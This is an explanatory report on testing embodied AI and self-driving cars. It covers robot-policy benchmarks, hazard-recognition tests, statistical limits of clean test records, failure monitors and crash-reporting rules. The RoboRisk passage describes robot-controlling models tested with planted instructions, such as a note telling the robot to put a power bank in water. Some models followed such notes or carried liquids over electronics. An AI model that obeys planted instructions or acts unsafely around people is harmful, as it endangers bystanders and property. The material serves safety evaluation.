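Researchers need real-world results to check whether simulated scores are useful. Those results are slow to collect, and success rates are hard to compare across laboratories because their lighting, furniture and robots differ.

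*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing policies in pairs. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own scenes and tasks. A central server assigned each evaluator two policies without revealing which they were. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting positions, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100 and chose the better one.

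The standard way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B),

where θ is a policy's strength and σ is the same squeezing function as in SAFE's score. If A's strength exceeds B's by 1, A should win 73% of comparisons. RoboArena's version also estimates how hard each task is, because two policies that both fail an impossible task reveal little about which is better.

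Atreya and colleagues collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. They also ran every policy on every task, 4,284 runs in all, to produce an exhaustive ranking. The pairwise ranking matched the exhaustive one better than a conventional evaluation with the same number of runs did. But the pairwise ranking shows only which policies evaluators prefer, so the top-ranked policy may still make dangerous mistakes, such as dropping a knife.

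### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Several teams have since compared their simulators with RoboArena. On picking tasks, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reached a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with real results, where 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a straight line. *RoboLab* (2026) put four policies in the same order as RoboArena, with a correlation of 0.68. A random order of four policies would match one time in 24, so this is modest evidence. *MESA* (2026) produced broadly the same ranking but placed two policies in the middle differently.

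World models have reached similar figures. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies, after only 100 hours of computing on high-end chips. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877. The model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reached 0.983 across six policies, but it received each policy's sequence of actions, apparently from the real runs, and only had to predict their outcomes. This is easier than testing a policy that has never controlled a robot.

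Google DeepMind ran one of the largest checks of video-based simulation, with over 1,600 real-world runs. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted the video model Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras. They tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in generated video and on real robots.

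They measured errors in the ranking with the *mean maximum rank violation*,

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[wrong order],

where Rᵢ is policy i's real success rate, and the last term is 1 if the prediction puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies really succeed 70%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the model swaps the best two. The violations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the MMRV is about 0.07. Swapping policies that are nearly equal therefore costs little.

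Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The researchers used an image editor to add soft toys, coloured cloths or unfamiliar objects to the scenes, then built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that nearby toys would lower the success rate least and that an unfamiliar object to pick up would lower it most. The MMRV was 0.06. In one generated video, the robot reached for a familiar banana when asked for a pink brush.

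These runs lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score the videos. The model also handled contact with small objects poorly, and once an object appeared from nowhere. The evidence supports using such a model to choose which version to test on a robot, but not to estimate how often that version will fail in a kitchen.

### Failures that world models get wrong

A developer needs to know how a policy fails to fix it or build a monitor for it. Zhang and colleagues compared seven world models with a simulator on 20 two-armed tasks. The best model's success rates correlated with the simulator's at 0.597, compared with 0.942 between repeated runs of the simulator.

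This is much lower than RoboWorld's 0.989, probably in part because Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task and then averaged the correlations. Errors on single tasks can cancel out in an overall score. A world model can therefore rank policies well overall but still poorly predict whether one of them can do a particular task.

The models were worse at predicting where in a task a policy would fail. For the same best model, the correlation fell to 0.052. In one task, arranging blocks by size, a policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the simulator's runs. One world model predicted this failure in only 6% of runs and showed 46% failing when the robot placed a block. A developer who relied on that model would work on how the robot places blocks rather than how it grasps the small one.

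The models also tended to underestimate how sharply success can drop. One policy succeeded in every run with a bottle turned to −60° and in none at −80°. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, 95.2% of the predicted changes were too small. The choice of pairs partly explains this, since all of them had shown large drops and no prediction can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. But it does not explain why many predictions were in the wrong direction.

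### Recognising a hazard

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks mostly test whether a model recognises danger. The original version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), included questions based on hospital injury reports. The best combination of model and written rules gave the desired answer 94.7% of the time.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, made the test harder in ASIMOV-2.0. It has three parts:

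- **Text (319 scenarios).** The model reads, for example, that a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth. It names the likely injury and its severity, and judges whether a proposed action would reduce the risk.
- **Video (287 scenarios).** The model watches a generated accident and gives the last moment at which someone could have prevented it.
- **Images (164 scenarios).** The model receives a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load, and points to objects the robot can handle safely.

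People supplied the correct answers. The three leading models of September 2025 averaged 92.3% accuracy in identifying the type of injury from text, but the best score for judging an action's effect was 74%. Recognising risks was harder in video, where GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower than in text. In the image test, models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models have overtaken these, so the differences between the tests are more informative than the scores.

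In July 2026, Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which covers decisions made while directing a robot. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), ASIMOV-Agentic measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. Hansen and Xu report that the new model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes when the area is clear, but they don't report how often it fails to do so.

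### Avoiding a hazard while acting

A model can know that water ruins electronics and still carry a cup of water over a laptop. Testing for this mistake requires having the model act. IS-Bench tests models on household tasks and checks safety conditions before, during and after a step, according to the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). After cooking, for example, the condition might be that the stove is off.

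The most current results come from RoboRisk, a benchmark that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, published in November. Its 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real arm test five abilities:

- refusing a harmful request, such as putting a phone in water
- planning a safe route, such as carrying a cup around a laptop
- reacting to a surprise, such as a cat that jumps into the laundry basket as the robot lifts a dumbbell towards it
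- ignoring planted instructions, such as a note asking the robot to put a power bank in water
- remembering earlier events, such as that the pan it is about to hand over has been on the heat

People classified each run as harmful, safe and successful, or safe but incomplete. Harmful runs include near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The table shows results without added safeguards.

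| Model | Simulation: harmful | Simulation: safe success | Real arm: harmful | Real arm: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 79% | 2 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 72% | 5 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 23% | Not run | Not run |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not run | Not run | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 75% | 2 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not run | Not run | 10 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

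The models did worst at planning safe routes. For example, GPT-6 Astra carried milk over a power strip. Apart from Luna and Grok, the models rarely followed planted instructions or lost track of a danger. Luna has no score on the real arm because it moved too unpredictably in early trials. Laboratory tests are limited in this way, since they may never produce scores for the least safe models.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the planning model written safety rules and added a fast model that judged each task, each action and each release or pour from the camera images before the robot could go ahead. Harm fell for every model, and four models caused none on the real arm. Run time with Astra and Sol rose by less than 2%. They did not test the written rules alone, so it is unclear how much the checks contributed.

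A low harm rate can also mean that a robot does very little. Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm on an adapted set of simulated tasks but completed only 28% of them safely. With the safeguards, the four harmless models each succeeded safely in 11 of 13 real tasks. The exceptions for all four were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. Astra and Sol had rarely declined such tasks in simulation, so the simulator was a poor guide to what these models would do when working around people.

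### How much a clean record proves

Thirteen runs without harm are weaker evidence than they sound. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the p for which this chance is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the 95% upper bound is roughly

p = 3/n.

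If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. After 13 clean runs, it could be as high as 21%. Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs with safeguards, which gives an upper bound of about 1.1%. But these were three runs each of 92 tasks. If repeated runs of a task always end the same way, there are only 92 independent results, and the bound is about 3%.

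Rachman and colleagues describe a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day. At that rate, such tests are far from what a hospital would need. The table counts each movement as one trial.

| Clean movements in testing | Upper bound on error rate | Errors this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 in 100 days |

The last row requires 300 days of testing without an error. In general, to show that a robot makes errors less than once in a given period, a developer has to run it for about three such periods without an error, and has to start again if the policy changes partway through.

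Comparing two policies also takes more runs than most laboratories can afford. Suppose one policy succeeds in 40 of 50 runs and another in 45 of 50. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.9 × 0.1/50) ≈ 0.07.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the policy that did worse may be the better one. If the true success rates are 80% and 90%, each policy needs about 200 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

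*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports that robotics papers typically include only 20 to 30 real-world runs per policy. With 20 runs each, a policy with a true success rate of 80% would tie with or beat one at 90% about a quarter of the time. Ranking more policies makes an error more likely, because seven policies form 21 pairs and each comparison can go wrong.

Badithela and colleagues' method limits the chance of any mistake in the whole ranking of policies to a set level, such as 5%. It divides this permitted chance of error among the pairs of policies. Once there is enough evidence to rank one pair, its share passes to the others, and further runs go to policies that are still hard to separate. Researchers can stop at any time and keep a valid partial ranking. The method needed up to 50% fewer real runs than other rigorous methods. Simulated scores can speed it up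 by helping to predict which pairs will be easy to separate. Wrong predictions slow the method down but do not invalidate the result.

### Why a tested robot still needs a monitor

All these bounds assume that the robot will work in conditions like those of the test. If the tests never turned the bottle beyond −60°, the policy would have a perfect record and fail every time in a home where someone left the bottle at −80°. As Or argues, a benchmark score cannot show whether a particular action is safe in the robot's current situation, which takes evidence from the moment of action.

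Developers use data from test runs to train monitors and set their alarm thresholds. A good policy rarely fails in ordinary tests, so developers may have to cause some failures deliberately.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) start from a successful run, keep its actions up to a chosen moment and alter the ones after it, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They then execute each altered sequence to see how it ends. This step is essential because labelling every altered run as a failure would have been wrong for 1,196 of the 1,680 runs in one simulated test set.

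Researchers used altered runs to retrain world models that had predicted success for most failing actions. On a real robot arm, a model retrained only on successes generated success-like images for 27 of 30 failing sequences. Adding altered runs to the training data reduced this to 10. In simulation, models retrained with altered runs distinguished successful from failing actions much better than models retrained with the same number of ordinary failures, probably because altered runs show different outcomes from the same starting point.

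The retrained models are not yet reliable failure detectors. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.74 on the type of simulated task that supplied the altered runs, but the models also wrongly predicted failure for more of the successful runs (38%, up from 31%). AUROC improved less on two other sets of tasks and stayed at 0.49 on a third, no better than guessing. Developers who want a monitor for a particular job will probably have to stage failures of that job to train it.

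## Incident reports from machines in public use

Some failures appear only after release, when thousands of machines meet situations that no test covered. The company that runs the machines usually learns of these failures first. Everyone else depends on what the company is required to report and on what bystanders notice. Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any embodied agents, so they give the best evidence of how well such reports work.

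### What companies must report after a crash

US companies have had to report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, since 2021. The current rules, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and cover self-driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's FSD. A crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

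| What happened | Self-driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
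| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| Near miss or traffic violation without a crash | No report | No report |

Each row applies only if none of the rows above it does. The five days start when the company hears of an alleged crash, even if it has not confirmed that the crash happened. A company can be fined up to $27,874 a day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three answers confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

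The 2025 amendment dropped most duplicate reports, the duty to report very minor contact, and a one-day deadline for some crashes. Most of the lost reports were probably of little use. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged 78% of 736 earlier crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. But the new thresholds could hide a pattern, such as a car repeatedly braking for no reason and being lightly hit from behind.

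The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names, 106 as of May 2026. That month, NHTSA rejected requests to add near misses and miles driven to the reports (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The agency uses the reports as an early warning of defects and does not intend them for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. According to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, the agency plans a permanent rule that may require companies to report fleet sizes and mileage.

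The written accounts are the weakest part of the reports. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an AI model read the accounts and judged whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. It wrongly answered no for 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag had deployed, and in all 20 the company's account did not mention the airbag. The model's answers also tended to follow the company's version of events. In 26 crashes, the damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven. AI searches of incident reports should therefore rely on the structured fields where possible.

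### Why California gave up counting disengagements

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every *disengagement*, a case where the system failed or the test driver took over for safety. Journalists often ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

The number of disengagements was a poor measure of safety. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in a city centre, even if its software is worse. A cautious test driver who takes over early makes testing safer but raises the company's disengagement count. California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles* notes that companies do not have to report disengagements once they operate under a deployment permit. The count would matter most at that stage, but a car without a driver has nobody on board to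 take over.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies will report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV had also proposed that companies report notices from police officers about traffic violations. Some rules took effect immediately, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that others will be phased in.

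Most of these events involve no crash, so the federal order would not cover them. They are also harder to leave unreported than disengagements, because a police notice or a stranded car leaves evidence outside the company. Hard braking is more ambiguous, since a car that brakes hard for a child has done the right thing. The number of hard-braking events is therefore useful mainly for finding places and software versions that need a closer look.

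### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, which makes it the only large US operator whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes on ordinary streets with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It leaves out freeways because it has driven too little on them so far.

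The table gives the number of crashes implied by Waymo's figures. The intervals are standard Poisson intervals for Waymo's count, with the human benchmark treated as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

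Chance cannot explain differences this large, but the intervals do not cover errors in the benchmark, which could be much larger. Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes because people do not report an estimated 32% of them to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they have a large effect. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who made neither adjustment and used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, found a human rate of 1.27.

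Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below the lower one. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might not have reported. The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

The IIHS study is a useful check because the institute is independent of Waymo, although it still relied on the company's mileage and crash reports. It covered about 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024. For each crash, three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, it is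 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

Some of the results behind the averages are uncertain. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to more than three times as high. In Waymo's newer figures, which cover many more miles, injury crashes with cyclists are 86% below its benchmark.

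Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often human and driverless crashes cause an injury. But airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%, so most of the improvement is probably real.

A more basic objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls safer-than-human driving "an unlivable standard". The average driver is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes Waymo prevents today, but a sober and attentive driver is a better one for deciding whether a particular crash was acceptable.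 Waymo has used such a driver as a standard in simulations. Nobody can calculate the actual crash rate of sober and attentive people, though, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

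If a fleet had no fatal crashes, the rule of three would put its fatal-crash rate below the human rate after about 136 million miles. Waymo can't use this rule because its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, and fatal-crash figures count every vehicle involved, whoever was at fault. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

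The number of miles needed then depends on how much safer the cars really are. The table gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming the human rate above.

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 330 million |
| 50% | About 1.1 billion |
| 20% | About 8 billion |

Waymo may reach the first figure soon. But if its advantage in fatal crashes is much smaller than in injury crashes, measuring it could take years, and the software will change many times in that period.

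### School buses in Austin

A self-driving car can repeatedly make a dangerous mistake and still have a low crash rate. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to do so. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of the incident.

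Much of the further evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses have stop-arm cameras that record drivers who pass illegally. The district sent NHTSA a list of 19 cases involving Waymo cars. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated its software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

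Waymo had found a fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. It updated the software again on 17 November. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that three days later, the Austin school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

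In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 cars to fix their software. The district's cameras kept recording violations, and the district had documented 23 by the time the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). In one of the later violations, on 12 January, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals, a mistake that better software alone would not have prevented.

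None of the incidents involved a collision, as Waymo's chief safety officer pointed out in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), so none had to appear in the crash reports. The cameras let the district check the company's assurances, and within weeks they showed that the first update had not solved the problem.

It is still unclear from the camera evidence whether Waymo's cars are more likely than human drivers to pass a stopped bus illegally. According to the NTSB, five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January. A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped buses, for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo could count its own encounters from its logs, and the district's cameras could help count those of human drivers. The NTSB has published preliminary findings, but its investigation remains open, and it intends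 to recommend ways to prevent similar incidents.

### Duties to keep watching after approval

The US system mostly reacts to crashes and complaints. Rules elsewhere make monitoring after release a condition of approval, which engineers call *in-service monitoring*.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, already requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after sale and to report critical ones to the authority that approved the car. A broader draft regulation would extend such duties to self-driving systems in general, requiring manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use, report serious events quickly and send regular summaries. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. New UN regulations normally enter into force about six months after adoption, so these duties could not begin before about the end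 of 2026, and only in countries that apply the regulation.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in some respects. It makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives and lets the regulator demand information from that company. Government inspectors can investigate incidents to establish their causes rather than assign blame. The government must also publish regular reports on how well authorised vehicles perform. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, and managers can be personally liable. Such a rule might have discouraged Cruise from leaving the dragging out of its report.

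The Act's safety principles must also aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Most of this system is not yet in operation. The government plans to have all of it in place in the second half of 2027 and to issue permits for small passenger pilots before then.

### When a robot injures someone

No national US rule comparable to the crash-reporting order covers robots in general. Who has to report an injury depends on where it happened and who got hurt.

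| Case | Who reports | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot injures a worker | Employer | Workplace safety agency (OSHA): a death within 8 hours; a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours |
| Household humanoid injures its owner | Manufacturer, importer or seller | Consumer safety agency (CPSC): within 24 hours of information that suggests a dangerous defect |
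| Delivery robot hits someone on a pavement | Depends on the state or city | Often set by a local permit |
| Driverless delivery van hits someone on a road | Manufacturer or operator named by NHTSA | NHTSA: within 5 days |

The van falls under the crash-reporting order because companies build it mainly for public roads. A delivery robot built for pavements probably does not, even if it crosses a road on every trip. The workplace reports arrive quickly but contain little technical detail. An employer must briefly describe what happened but need not provide the robot's software version or log. An investigator who wanted to know whether the same policy had hurt people in other warehouses would have to ask each one.

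Most documented deaths involve conventional industrial robots. Larry Layne (2023), of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. In November 2023, an industrial robot in a South Korean vegetable-packing plant crushed a man who was inspecting it. Police suspected that it had mistaken him for a box of peppers. If so, the accident was a failure of perception, and a better speed limit might have made it survivable but would not have prevented it.

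Reports about newer machines are scattered. The technology site *404 Media* described a September 2024 police report that a Starship delivery robot had knocked down an Arizona State University employee. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure sued the company. He alleged, among other things, that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. Nobody was hurt, and Figure disputes his claims. If his account is accurate, safety engineers would want to learn from this near miss, which became public only through the lawsuit.

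Safety standards for legged robots are also unfinished. Many existing rules for industrial robots assume that cutting the power makes a machine safe, which is not true of a humanoid. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, on legs or wheels. Such standards often take about three years to develop. They cover how manufacturers design a machine and do not by themselves require anyone to report an injury.

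In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Like the Act's logging duty, this duty is postponed and does not apply directly to machinery, so most robots will fall outside it unless the Commission adds a similar requirement to the machinery law. A separate EU law already requires manufacturers of consumer products to notify authorities of accidents that cause death or serious harm to health, which should cover many household robots.

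Even a complete list of robot injuries would not show which robots are safest, because it would leave out how much each robot was used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives an example from self-driving cars. The number of incidents was roughly flat over time, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although neither trend was statistically significant. The rate is also doubtful because it divides incidents from several regions by miles driven only in California. For robots, the natural equivalent of miles would be hours of operation near people. A delivery company that reports ten injuries may have safer robots than one that reports two, if its robots spend ten times as many hours on crowded pavements.
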